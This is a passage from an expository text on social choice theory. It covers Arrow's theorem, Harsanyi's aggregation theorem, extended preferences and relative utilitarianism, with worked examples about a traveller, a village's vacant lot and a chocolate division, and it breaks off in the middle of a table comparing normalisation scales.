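The traveller was indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. On this domain she would have to prefer the lottery, because it is three times as likely to give her something better than Bangkok as something worse. If people have vNM preferences, as she does, a rule can meet the same conditions only if each person sorts the options into acceptable and unacceptable and is indifferent between options in the same class. The rule is then approval voting, in which the option acceptable to the most people wins.

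Brandl and Brandt cite some experimental support for their assumption about gambles. But anyone using their result must first know that the people concerned rank lotteries in this unusual way, and many people may care how good the better prize is as well as how likely it is.

### Taking tastes as given

Abram Bergson proposed in 1938 that economists could describe social welfare by a function E that assigns a number to every allocation of goods, with higher numbers for better allocations. Paul Samuelson developed the idea in 1947. If the function respects the Pareto condition, including unanimous indifference, we can write it as

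E(x) = W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)),

where Uᵢ is any set of ordinal utilities that represents person i's preferences, and W combines them. Arrow claimed in 1951 that his theorem ruled out any satisfactory function of this kind.

Ian Little replied in 1952 that welfare economics takes people's tastes as given. If tastes change, he wrote, we have "a new world and a new order", and the new social ranking need not be related to the old one. Samuelson made the same point in 1967 using the 2,197 preference profiles possible for three people and three options. Bergson needed a social ranking for only one of them, which "could be any one, but it is only one". John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about adding up utilities also treats one profile at a time.

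Amartya Sen answered in 1977 that a theory that must work for whichever profile turns up has an unrestricted domain. Samuelson's position is distinctive because it includes no conditions linking one profile to another. For the town, a theorist could fill in a table of 2,197 rows, one for each profile, with a separate judgement in each. Arrow's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes independence, a condition on how the rows relate to each other, which she has not accepted.

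This escapes the theorem but makes the theory less informative. If nothing links the rankings for different preference profiles, the town might rank the park above the pool, then reverse that ranking just because a resident has switched from tea to coffee. To explain why that would be absurd, the theorist has to say which changes in preference should matter, and that is a condition linking profiles. Arrow accepted in 1983 that functions like Bergson's exist, and said that the real issue was what consistency to require between different societies.

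### The single-profile theorems

In 1976, Robert Parks and, independently, Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng tried to show that there was a dictator even if we consider only one profile. They replaced independence with neutrality. In its single-profile form, neutrality requires that if each person ranks x against y the same way they rank z against w, the social ranking must also order x against y the same way it orders z against w. Together with the Pareto condition, this implies that one person's strict preferences always prevail, provided that every possible pattern of preferences over three options occurs somewhere among the available options.

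The main step is short with two people. Suppose person 1 prefers both c and d to x, person 2 prefers x to both, and both people prefer c to d. Neutrality requires c and d to both rank above x, both rank below it, or both tie with it. If they both tied with x, they would also tie with each other, which the Pareto condition forbids. So one person prevails, and by neutrality the same person prevails in every other disagreement.

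The word "dictator" may overstate the problem. Aanund Hylland pointed out in 1986 that in a single profile, a dictator may only be someone who happens to be on the winning side every time. Resident 2 ranks the pool budgets exactly as the majority does, but she has one vote like everybody else.

Samuelson objected to neutrality itself. In 1977 he asked how an impartial observer should divide 100 chocolates between two people. Suppose person 1 has all of them, and the observer thinks it would be better to give one to person 2. Person 1 would lose and person 2 would gain. The same is true if person 2 gets all 100, so neutrality requires the observer to consider that an improvement too. Samuelson remarked that one need not be "a doctrinaire egalitarian" to find this requirement astonishing. The same reasoning makes it better to give person 2 everything than to divide the chocolates equally. Robert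 Pollak gave a non-economic example in 1979. If some jurors can elect Smith as foreman over the others' opposition, neutrality would let them convict the defendant over the same opposition.

The chocolates example also shows that knowing everyone's preferences completely may settle little. If both people are selfish and like chocolate, we know the profile in advance. There are 101 ways to share out the whole chocolates, and the two people have opposite preferences over every pair of them. The Pareto condition only requires an observer to respect unanimous preferences, so the observer could rank all 101 in any order without violating it.

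### Does using only rankings imply neutrality?

Kemp and Ng replied that neutrality merely expressed the requirement that only individual rankings count, and that they weren't defending it as reasonable. If they were right, Samuelson could not reject neutrality and still do without measurements of preference strength. David Mayston used the following pair of rankings to argue that they were wrong.

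| Person | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | z | w | y |
| 2 | w | y | x | z |

Suppose person 1 ranks four options x, z, w, y from best to worst, and person 2 ranks them w, y, x, z. Person 1 prefers x to y and z to w, and person 2 disagrees about both pairs, so if x and y tie socially, neutrality implies that z and w tie as well. But both people prefer w to y and x to z, so the Pareto condition puts w above y and x above z. If x and y tie, w must then be above z, which contradicts neutrality. The rankings give a reason to treat the two pairs differently, since person 1 ranks z and w between x and y, while person 2 ranks x and y between w and z. Someone who judges the disagreement about x and y to be evenly balanced can therefore reasonably side with person 2 about z and w, using only the order in which people rank the options.

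Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, side with Mayston and Samuelson on this point. They trace Parks's argument to an assumption that W stays the same when we change the utility numbers, although Bergson and Samuelson had said W would change with them.

In the chocolate example, let each person's utility be the number of chocolates she gets, and let W be the smaller of the two numbers. An equal division then scores 50, and a division that gives person 1 only 10 chocolates scores 10. These utilities are only ordinal, so we could multiply person 1's numbers by ten. If W stayed the same, the equal division would still score 50, the smaller of 500 and 50, but the unequal one would score 90, the smaller of 100 and 90. To keep the original ranking, we have to change W so that it first divides person 1's number by ten. Parks instead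 required a fixed W to give the same ranking on every scale. That condition leads to neutrality and so to a dictator, but using ordinal utilities doesn't require it.

Fleurbaey and Mongin also criticize the tradition they defend. Bergson and Samuelson required only that W satisfy the Pareto condition, so their theory could not guide policy. Samuelson was also inconsistent in rejecting neutrality while praising independence, at least in politics. He discussed examples with a single good, in which selfish people can have only one profile of preferences and independence makes no difference. With two or more goods, people's preferences can vary in ways that independence requires us to ignore.

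### Fair shares from indifference curves

A rule based on 1978 work by Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler uses that information to choose between allocations. An indifference curve joins all the baskets of goods that a person finds equally good. Suppose Ann and Bob share ten apples and ten oranges. For each of them, we follow the indifference curve through the basket they receive until we reach a basket with equal numbers of apples and oranges. The size of this equivalent basket measures how well they have done, and the rule favours the allocation in which the smaller of the two equivalent baskets is largest.

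Ann starts with six apples and two oranges, and Bob with four apples and eight oranges. We consider moving one apple and one orange from Bob to Ann. The table shows the equivalent baskets if both people think an apple is worth one orange, and if both think it is worth three.

| Value of an apple | Ann before | Bob before | Ann after | Bob after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One orange | 4 of each | 6 of each | 5 of each | 5 of each | Move the fruit |
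| Three oranges | 5 of each | 5 of each | 6 of each | 4 of each | Leave it |

In the second row, for example, Ann's original basket is worth 6 × 3 + 2 = 20 oranges to her. An apple and an orange together are worth 4 oranges, so her basket is as good as five apples and five oranges.

As in Fleurbaey's example about envy, Ann favours the move and Bob opposes it in both rows, so independence requires the same verdict in both. The rule breaks this condition because its verdict also depends on baskets that nobody proposes to hand out. It uses only each person's ranking of baskets, without comparing how much satisfaction Ann and Bob get from their fruit, and it treats the two people alike.

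The rule can also be stated without knowing Ann's and Bob's preferences. It covers every profile in which people care only about their own baskets, prefer more to less and have continuous preferences. Knowing in advance that these general conditions hold is useful because they ensure that everyone has an equivalent basket to compare. The rule avoids a dictator by using more of the information in people's rankings, and a theorist who knew the exact profile in advance could do no better by ignoring that information.

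Knowing Ann's and Bob's preferences fully also doesn't settle how to compare their shares. Suppose each has five apples and five oranges, but Ann thinks an apple is worth three oranges while Bob thinks an orange is worth three apples. If we measure their shares in baskets with equal numbers of apples and oranges, they are equally well off. Taking an apple and an orange from Bob to give to Ann would leave him with four of each, which is worse under the rule. If we measure in apples alone, Ann's basket is as good to her as 6⅔ apples and Bob's is as good to him as 20. The same move would raise Ann to 8 apples and reduce Bob to 16, which is better under the rule.

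In 1983 Arrow discussed a version of the rule that adds up such measures instead of using the smallest. In the first row of the table, the total is the same before and after the transfer, so this version would rank the two allocations equally, whereas the original rule ranks the second higher. Bergson wrote in 1966 that a "rule of equity" has to settle questions of distribution. Ann's and Bob's rankings of baskets determine what each would accept in exchange for an apple, but choosing between mixed fruit and apples as a measure, or between the smallest share and the total, is a judgement about what is fair between them.

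## Do preferences settle how much each person counts?

Ann's and Bob's rankings of baskets don't show how strongly either of them prefers one basket to another. Their preferences over gambles contain more information, because we can use them to construct vNM utilities. In 1955, John Harsanyi argued that if social preferences meet the vNM axioms and respect unanimous individual preferences, they must rank outcomes by a sum of people's vNM utilities. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to add up an act's good and bad effects on each person but never argued for adding, and that Harsanyi claimed to provide the missing justification. To add utilities, though, we need to know how much one person's utility counts against another's, and a preference theorist would like people's preferences to settle that too.

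### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The theorem concerns a fixed group of people and a set of lotteries over outcomes. It has three conditions:

- Each person has vNM preferences over the lotteries.
- Society, or an observer judging on its behalf, has vNM preferences over the same lotteries.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

Let uᵢ(p) be person i's expected utility from lottery p, and let V(p) be society's. Then there are weights a₁, …, aₙ and a constant c such that, for every lottery p,

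V(p) = a₁u₁(p) + … + aₙuₙ(p) + c.

We can choose weights that are all positive if society also prefers one lottery to another whenever somebody does and nobody prefers the other.

Two people are enough to show why. Suppose Ann and Bob are the only residents of a village with a vacant lot, which can stay empty or become a park, a pool or a library. Ann wants the park and has no use for the pool, while Bob wants the pool and has no use for the park. Each would find the library exactly as good as a coin toss between their favourite and an empty lot. If we set the empty lot at 0 and each person's favourite at 1, their vNM utilities are:

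| Option | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Empty lot | 0 | 0 |
| Park | 1 | 0 |
| Pool | 0 | 1 |
| Library | ½ | ½ |

A coin toss between the park and the pool gives Ann and Bob each an expected utility of ½, the same as the library. Both are indifferent between the coin toss and the library, so the village must be too. Let the village's utility be 0 for the empty lot, a₁ for the park and a₂ for the pool. The village's expected utility from the coin toss is ½a₁ + ½a₂, so its utility from the library must be the same, which is a₁ times Ann's utility from the library plus a₂ times Bob's.

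We can treat other options the same way. Suppose a sports centre would be worth 0.8 to Ann and 0.6 to Bob. An even chance of the sports centre or the empty lot is then worth 0.4 to Ann and 0.3 to Bob. A lottery with a 0.4 chance of the park, a 0.3 chance of the pool and a 0.3 chance of the empty lot has the same values for them. Since both residents are indifferent between these lotteries, half the social utility of the sports centre equals 0.4a₁ + 0.3a₂, so its full social utility is 0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂. The method works because mixing two lotteries mixes Ann's, Bob's and the village's expected utilities in the same proportions, so the village's utility must be a linear function of theirs.

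This conclusion excludes some views that many people find attractive. Someone might prefer the library to the coin toss because the toss is certain to leave one resident with nothing. The theorem's conditions rule out that preference, since neither resident shares it. Greaves mentions that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition for lotteries.

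The theorem constrains a₁ and a₂ much less. They must be positive if the village respects Ann's preference for the park and Bob's for the pool when the other resident is indifferent. But the park is the best of the four original options if a₁ is 3 and a₂ is 1, and the pool is best if those values are swapped. Both pairs of values are compatible with all of Ann's and Bob's preferences.

### Weights and units

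Setting both weights to 1 would not by itself make Ann and Bob count equally, because the size of a weight means nothing until we have chosen the units of the utilities it multiplies. Suppose the village gives Ann a weight of 2 and Bob a weight of 1. If we double all of Ann's utilities, which still represent her preferences equally well, and halve her weight, both weights become 1 but the weighted sum stays the same.

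| Option | Bob | Ann, old scale | 2 × Ann + Bob | Ann, doubled | Ann + Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pool | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Library | ½ | ½ | 1½ | 1 | 1½ |

The social utilities are the same as before, but the weights are now equal. We can make any pair of positive weights equal this way, so we can't infer that a society treats people equally just because an unweighted sum represents its preferences. Harsanyi seemed to claim that his theorem established utilitarianism in its usual, unweighted form. Greaves accepts the objection that the theorem supports only a weighted version.

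Equal weights would be meaningful if we had a common unit for comparing what Ann gains from the park with what Bob gains from the pool. We could stipulate one, for instance by measuring everyone's preferences on a scale from 0 to 1, but neither Ann's preferences nor Bob's require us to.

Harsanyi's theorem still relies on some comparison between people. John Broome argued in 1991 that this comparison enters with completeness, the assumption that society can rank every pair of options. To rank the park against the pool, the village has to judge whether Ann's gain matters more than Bob's. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, agrees that the premises conceal an assumption that comparisons are possible, but doubts that we can locate it in completeness alone. On this reading, the theorem assumes that somebody will compare Ann's gains with Bob's, and shows that the comparisons must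 take the form of a weighted sum.

### One profile at a time

Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, describes Harsanyi's result as a single-profile theorem, meaning that it takes everyone's preferences as fixed. If Bob loses interest in the pool and now likes the library best, the theorem still applies, but the new weights need not be related to the old ones. Ann's weight could fall from 2 to 1/10, even if her preferences and the scale used for them stay the same. Amartya Sen objected in 1986 that an argument for utilitarianism should determine the weights independently of the utilities it adds up.

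Even for one profile and one choice of scales, several sets of weights may produce the same social ranking. If Ann and Bob have identical preferences and we give them identical utilities, weights of ½ and ½ produce the same ranking as 1 and 0, or even 2 and −1. The choice of weights makes no difference while Ann and Bob agree, but it would matter if they disagreed. The weights are unique only if we can't write anyone's utility function as a weighted sum of other people's plus a constant.

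Mongin proved a multi-profile version of the theorem to answer Sen's objection. His rule takes as its input a list of vNM utility functions, one for each person, and has to give a social ranking for every such list. It must satisfy three conditions:

- The social ranking always meets the vNM axioms.
- Society is indifferent whenever everyone is.
- The ranking of two lotteries depends only on the utilities that people get from those two.

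If there are at least three basic outcomes, a single set of weights then applies to every list, and it is unique except that we can multiply all the weights by the same positive number. If we also require that swapping two people's utility functions not change the ranking, the weights are equal.

A theorist could state this rule before knowing anything about Ann and Bob, but its inputs are utility functions, which contain more than preferences. With equal weights, the park and the pool tie if each is worth 1 to the person who wants it. If we double Ann's numbers, the park wins, although nobody's preferences have changed. Mongin showed that a rule has a dictator if it ignores such changes of scale and meets both a strong Pareto condition and the last condition on the list. This is because, if Ann and Bob both have some weight, we can reverse how the rule settles any disagreement between them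 by making Ann's numbers large or small enough. Preferences over gambles therefore don't avoid Arrow's result unless we add information about how people's scales compare.

Harsanyi sometimes derived equal weights by requiring the function that combines people's utilities to treat them symmetrically. Mongin rejects this step because, in the single-profile theorem, that function depends on the profile and on the chosen utility scales, so it could be symmetrical only by chance.

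### Does vNM utility measure well-being?

Sen and Weymark also objected that Harsanyi had not shown that vNM utilities measure how well off people are. This would be a problem even if we knew how to compare Ann with Bob. On a scale from Amsterdam at 0 to Cardiff at 1, the traveller's utility for Bangkok was 3/4. It doesn't follow that Bangkok gives her three quarters of the benefit of Cardiff. She may think it only slightly more than half as good, but still rank it equal to a 3/4 chance of Cardiff because she dislikes risk.

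Suppose each village resident's well-being is the square of their vNM utility. The empty lot still gives them a well-being of 0 and their favourite still gives them 1, but the library now gives them ¼ instead of ½.

| Option | Total vNM utility | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Park | 1 | 1 |
| Pool | 1 | 1 |
| Library | 1 | ½ |

A utilitarian who adds up well-being ranks the library last. Adding vNM utilities, which here means adding the square roots of people's well-being, ranks it equal with the others. This rule is prioritarian, because it gives extra importance to benefits for people who are worse off. So if well-being and vNM utility differ in this way, a society that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions isn't utilitarian in Bentham's sense.

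Harsanyi replied in 1977 that Sen wanted to represent each person's interests by a vNM utility function while refusing to call it a measure of welfare. He called this a "camouflage operation". Most decision theorists have sided with Sen on the general point. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had already called it a fallacy in 1957 to infer from vNM utilities how strongly people prefer one thing to another. According to Mongin, the experimental evidence available by 1990 was also largely against the idea that vNM utilities match the strengths of preference that people reveal in other ways.

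Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "well-being" already had an exact scale. Suppose a mover carrying cubic packages asks whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. The question has no definite answer, because "twice as big" could refer to side length, face area or volume. The movers' use of "big" determines which of two cubes is bigger, but not by how much. Greaves suggests that writers on utilitarianism before the 1940s were in a similar position. They could say that one life was better than another for the person living it, but their use of "well-being" didn't determine whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another.

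Scientists often make such terms more exact as their theories improve. Newton's followers believed that an object's mass didn't depend on its speed and that its momentum was its mass times its speed. No quantity in special relativity fits both claims. Textbooks now define "mass" as one of the two nearest quantities, without changing the subject. On Greaves's view, Harsanyi could likewise decide to measure well-being by vNM utility and then prove that utilitarianism in this more exact sense follows from his conditions.

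She adds that it is surprisingly hard to find a rival scale. She knows of only three proposals that don't start from vNM utilities:

- Assume that well-being is happiness, and count the distinguishable steps between one level of happiness and another.
- Make the same assumption, and use whatever physical quantity turns out to underlie happiness, such as the firing rate of certain neurons.
- Divide a life into components such as health and housing, and use a scale on which their contributions simply add up.

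A preference theorist cannot use the first two, and Greaves finds it implausible that components like health and housing contribute separately. The experiments Mongin mentions suggest another candidate, since people can apparently report how strongly they prefer things without considering gambles. If those reports are reliable enough to define a scale, there is a serious alternative to Harsanyi's choice. Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" was somewhat indefinite and that Harsanyi made no mistake. By the same reasoning, somebody who measures well-being by the square of vNM utility may make no mistake either, and would call the same social ranking prioritarian. Greaves accepts that the dispute is about words. The village's decision depends on how it ranks the options, whatever we call that ranking.

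Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply to Sen without changing what anyone means by well-being. They begin with a classical utilitarian who already has a number for each person's well-being in each outcome and ranks outcomes by the total. The numbers for each person rank outcomes in the order that person prefers, but they don't have to be vNM utilities. Fleurbaey and Mongin then assume that her ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets the vNM axioms and respects unanimous indifference.

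The village shows why this assumption is powerful. If well-being is the square of vNM utility, the utilitarian finds the park and the pool equally good, so by the vNM axioms she must find a coin toss between them just as good as either. Ann and Bob are both indifferent between the coin toss and the library, so she must be too. That makes the library as good as the park, but her totals put it lower, so she can't meet both requirements with these numbers. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that, if people's well-being can vary independently enough, the only well-being numbers that avoid such contradictions are vNM utilities. So any observer who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being in the original utilitarian's sense.

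A utilitarian could resist by refusing to respect unanimous preferences over lotteries and instead maximising expected total well-being, which is 1 for the coin toss and ½ for the library. But suppose we improve the library until it has a vNM utility of 0.6 for each resident. Both now prefer it to the coin toss, yet their total well-being from it is only 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, so the utilitarian would still choose the coin toss. A preference theorist can't easily accept that result, so she has good reason to grant Fleurbaey and Mongin's assumption.

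Weymark continued to oppose treating expected utility as a measure of well-being. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), he conceded that Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of the theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he argued that it gave no compelling moral reason to treat utility as more than a ranking. He also found that another of Broome's proposals relied on comparisons of preference strength in addition to the usual axioms.

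None of these replies determines the weights. Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that their weights may be unequal, which they consider a weakness from a utilitarian point of view. Their classical utilitarian also starts with well-being numbers that she can compare between people, and they don't explain where those numbers come from.

### The impartial observer

Harsanyi already proposed a source for such comparisons in 1953. He asked us to imagine an observer who has an equal chance of being each member of society. When the observer considers being Ann, she imagines having Ann's tastes and circumstances, so she ranks lotteries for that position as Ann does. If she also has vNM preferences over which person to be, she ranks outcomes by their average utility across the positions she might occupy.

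Suppose an observer assigns these utilities to being Ann or Bob in the village:

| Option | Being Ann | Being Bob | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty lot | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Park | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Pool | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Library | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The observer favours the pool. (John Rawls later argued that people who didn't know their position should judge each option by the worst position they might end up in, which would make the library best.) Her utilities for being Ann are a stretched and shifted version of Ann's own, and likewise for Bob. The pool makes three times as much difference to her when she imagines being Bob as the park does when she imagines being Ann. That ratio plays the same role as the weights in the aggregation theorem, and it comes from the observer's preferences. Another observer could respect Ann's and Bob's tastes equally well but think that the park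 makes three times as much difference to Ann as the pool does to Bob, in which case she would choose the park.

An "extended preference" is a preference between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. Greaves and Lederman explain why extended preferences appeal to preference theorists. If someone donates $5 for a mosquito net, she loses far less well-being than the child who sleeps under it can expect to gain. A theory of welfare has to allow for such comparisons, but ordinary preferences consist of a separate ranking for each person. An extended preference for being Makena and eating meat over being Laurence and eating fish compares the two people. Preferences over lotteries between such positions can also show whether one person's gain is larger than another's.

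It isn't obvious that we can have extended preferences. Makena knows she can't be Laurence, so what would she be preferring? Matthew Adler has suggested treating an extended preference as a belief about who is better off, but this bases comparisons on beliefs, when the aim was to base them on preferences. Alex Voorhoeve has suggested asking what Makena would rather learn about herself if severe amnesia had made her forget who she was. Greaves and Lederman think she doesn't need amnesia. David Lewis described a madman called Heimson who believes that he himself is David Hume, even though he may know that Heimson isn't Hume. If someone can have a belief about his own place in the world that goes beyond the facts about who did what, he can have a preference of the same kind. He can also have it while knowing that it isn't satisfied, just as someone can prefer to be healthy while knowing she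 is ill. Ordinary preferences are then the special case where a person compares situations but always imagines being herself.

### Must everyone have the same extended preferences?

If extended preferences differ, we have to know whose to use. Harsanyi thought that they must ultimately be the same for everyone. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, reconstructs his argument as follows. People's preferences have causes, such as upbringing and biology, and people subject to exactly the same causes have the same preferences. So psychologists could in principle find one formula that gives anyone's preferences from their causes. We can then include all those causes in our descriptions of the lives being compared. The description of Ann's life, for example, would include everything that made her prefer parks to pools. Since the descriptions now include every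 difference between people that could affect their preferences, it seems that nothing remains to make people rank the lives differently.

Broome's objection is that describing a cause of someone's preferences doesn't stop it from affecting them. He illustrates the mistake with someone who cares about comfort c and excitement e, and who cares more about comfort as she ages. At age t, we can represent her preferences by

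U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

Suppose she has 100 units of comfort and 10 of excitement. In base 10, log c is 2 and log e is 1, so U is 1.25 at age 25 and 1.5 at age 50. We can divide the formula by t/100 without changing how she ranks combinations of comfort and excitement at any age. The result is then 5 at age 25 and 3 at age 50, which reverses which age has the higher number. Neither formula shows which age she prefers, because age determines her preferences here and isn't one of the things she is comparing.

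The universal formula for extended preferences has the same limitation. It gives a complete ranking of lives for each set of causes, but doesn't combine these rankings into one. For example, Broome prefers being an academic, with an academic's values and pay, to being a financial adviser, with a financial adviser's values and pay. He prefers the academic life because he cares about knowledge now, though he realises he would care less about it as a financial adviser. He would expect a financial adviser to have the opposite preference for similar reasons. His own background shapes the values he uses to compare the two lives, even when he includes that background in the description of one of them.

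Broome finds another argument in Harsanyi's work, one that doesn't depend on causes. If I had all of Ann's characteristics and lived in her circumstances, nothing of my own personality would remain. So that life would be exactly as good for me as it is for Ann, and the same is true for anyone else who imagines living it. If people prefer whatever would be better for them, everyone must rank such lives the same way.

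Broome accepts every part of the argument except the premise that people prefer what would be better for them. The premise might be true because satisfying our preferences makes our lives go better. But then Broome's preference for the academic life would make academics better off than financial advisers, which it can hardly do. Or it might be true because people usually recognise what is good for them. In that case preferences are only evidence of what is good and can be wrong, so the argument shows at most that rational and well-informed people would agree. Broome doubts even that, because he doubts that every pair of lives can be ranked on a single scale. He values knowledge and the financial adviser values luxury, and he doesn't think either of them must be irrational or misinformed.

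Someone who thinks that only happiness matters could reply that such a scale exists, but she would then be comparing people by their happiness and wouldn't need their extended preferences. Broome is sure that we can compare people's well-being, and concludes that we must do so on some basis other than preferences.

Greaves and Lederman also reject the claim that everyone has the same extended preferences, at least if being rational and informed doesn't already include having correct views about what is good. A preference theorist therefore has to combine different people's extended preferences into one ranking of well-being, which is another problem of the kind that Harsanyi's theorem was meant to solve. They argue that she will then face at least one of three difficulties:

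- The ranking may conflict with people's preferences about their own lives. For example, if many people would rather be Ann with a pool than Ann with a park, counting their preferences could imply that the pool is better for her, although she prefers the park.
- The ranking may leave a great many comparisons between people unsettled. If we accept only comparisons on which everyone agrees, for instance, we can't compare Broome with the financial adviser.
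- The connection between what people prefer and what is better for them may become holistic and ungrounded, in a way that Greaves and Lederman find deeply unattractive.

They conclude that preference theorists should stop trying to base comparisons between people on extended preferences. One alternative they discuss is to try to derive the comparisons from the structure of each person's ordinary preference ordering.

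## Can a formula put everyone's preferences on one scale?

If there are finitely many options, everyone who isn't indifferent between all of them has a best option and a worst one. A preference theorist who can't rely on extended preferences could compare people by giving each person 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best. Adding up these numbers gives a rule called relative utilitarianism. It uses no information about people except their preferences over lotteries, and anyone can state it before knowing what those preferences are.

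### From worst to best

Let uᵢ be any vNM utility function for person i, and let mᵢ and Mᵢ be its lowest and highest values among the options. Relative utilitarianism ranks each option x by the total

S(x) = Σᵢ (uᵢ(x) − mᵢ) / (Mᵢ − mᵢ).

The score doesn't depend on which utility function we start with. With utilities of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff, the traveller's score for Bangkok is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 3/4, the same as when Amsterdam was 0 and Cardiff was 1. Any constant we add to her utilities cancels in the subtraction, and any number we multiply them by cancels in the division.

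### Deriving the rule

Harsanyi's theorem does not fix the weights on people's utilities, so a village could count Ann's utility three times as much as Bob's. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) fix the weights by adding conditions that link different preference profiles. They assume that society, like each person, has von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) preferences over lotteries, and prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that meets seven conditions.

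| Condition | In words |
|---|---|
| Individualism | If everyone is indifferent between all options, so is society. |
| Non-triviality | Society isn't always indifferent between all options. |
| No ill will | Society doesn't oppose a person's preferences when nobody else cares. |
| Anonymity | Swapping two people's preferences doesn't change the social ranking. |
| Monotonicity | In certain cases, when one person's preferences change, the social ranking moves in the same direction. |
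| Continuity | Small changes in people's preferences don't cause abrupt changes in society's, in a specially weakened sense. |
| Independence of redundant alternatives | If everyone finds some options exactly as good as lotteries over the rest, what people think of those options doesn't affect how society ranks the rest. |

The last condition, which replaces Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the most important. To say from their preferences alone that Ann prefers x to y more strongly than Bob prefers y to x, we have to look at how they compare x and y with other options, which Arrow's condition forbids. Dhillon and Mertens therefore allow strength of preference to matter and keep a much weaker kind of independence.

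In *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, Börgers and Choo (2017) derive equal weights more simply. They apply Harsanyi's weighted sum to 0–1 utilities and let the weights change whenever anyone's preferences do. They first require separability, meaning that how society trades off Ann's gains against Bob's depends only on Ann's and Bob's preferences. With at least three people, each person's weight can then depend only on that person's own preferences. Society therefore can't, for example, give someone extra weight because her tastes are unusual.

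Their second step uses a condition much like independence of redundant alternatives. In the village, Ann and Bob both found the library as good as a coin toss between the park and the pool. Suppose Ann's utility for the library falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Both residents now find it as good as a lottery with a 0.3 chance of the park, a 0.5 chance of the pool and a 0.2 chance of the empty lot. The library is still redundant, so the village must rank the park, the pool, the empty lot and all lotteries over them as it did before. That ranking determines Ann's weight relative to Bob's, so her weight can't depend on what she thinks of the library. If the possible preferences are varied enough, a chain of such changes leads from any preferences she might have to any others, and her weight has to be the same for all of them. Society therefore can't give her less weight because it considers her taste bad.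 Anonymity then makes everyone's weight equal.

This derivation requires more than six times as many options as people, and it leaves out some profiles, including those in which two people have identical preferences. Dhillon and Mertens cover those profiles too, but they have to assume continuity. Without that assumption, a person's weight could depend on how many others share her preferences. Amrita Dhillon published another derivation in 1998, but Börgers and Choo found errors in it, and nobody has established whether its main result is correct.

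### An option nobody would choose

Suppose Ann, Bea and Cal must choose between x and y. Ann and Bea prefer x, and Cal prefers y. Each person's favourite scores 1 and the other option scores 0, so x wins by 2 to 1.

Now there is a third option, z, which Ann and Bea like least. They each find y exactly as good as a lottery with a 0.8 chance of x and a 0.2 chance of z, so their score for y is 0.8. Cal still likes y best, and he thinks x and z are equally bad.

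| Options | Total for x | Total for y | Total for z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | |
| x, y and z | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 0.8 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.6 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |

The winner is now y, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y, and everyone prefers y to z. The same reversal occurs whenever Ann and Bea value y at more than 0.5. Gonczarowski and Segev (2026), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, note that Arrow criticised the 0–1 rule for this kind of sensitivity in 1951, and called it "extremely unsatisfactory".

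A defender could reply that adding z to the list gives us information about Ann and Bea. Before, we knew only that they preferred x. Now we know that they would accept y rather than run more than a 20 per cent risk of z, so getting y instead of x may be a small loss for them.

But Cal's preference for y over x still counts as 1, because nothing on the list is worse for him than x. Suppose we add a fourth option, w, which Ann and Bea like exactly as much as y but which Cal dreads. If he finds x as good as a 0.8 chance of y and a 0.2 chance of w, his score for x rises from 0 to 0.8. The total for x is then 2.8, the total for y is still 2.6, and x wins again. The winner therefore depends on which bad options happen to be on the list.

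Dhillon and Mertens avoid this by using a "universal" set of options, large enough to include everyone's best and worst possibilities as well as the options under discussion. If the set never changes, the scales don't either, so adding z to the agenda makes no difference. In 2000, Uzi Segal found a more natural limit for the problem of dividing a bundle of goods. He allowed for the possibility that nobody receives anything.

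The universal set removes the reversal, but someone has to decide what belongs in it. Suppose it includes a catastrophe so bad that the choice between x and y hardly matters. Ann and Bea might then each gain 0.001 from having x instead of y, while Cal, who fears the catastrophe less, gains 0.003 from having y instead of x. Cal's gain is larger than theirs combined, so y wins because of how the three feel about a catastrophe that isn't one of the options being decided between. With a milder worst case, x might win. A theorist who wants to specify the rule in advance therefore has to choose the universal set as well, and she can't determine which set to use from people's preferences over its members.

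### Equal variance

The 0–1 scale uses only two points in each person's ranking. We could instead choose units so that everyone's utilities have the same variance, which is the average squared distance from their mean. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argued in 2020 that this is the most plausible way to give everyone an equal say. To compare x with y, we take the difference between each person's utilities for x and y and divide it by that person's standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

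On both scales, y comes out best under Ann, Bea and Cal's original preferences over x, y and z. To see how the scales can disagree, suppose that Ann and Bea value y at 0.6 instead of 0.8, Cal's preferences stay the same, and x and y each come in two colours that nobody cares about.

| Scale | List of options | Ann's and Bea's combined gain from x over y | Cal's gain from y over x | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
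| 0–1 | One colour each, and z | 0.80 | 1.00 | y |
| 0–1 | Two colours each, and z | 0.80 | 1.00 | y |
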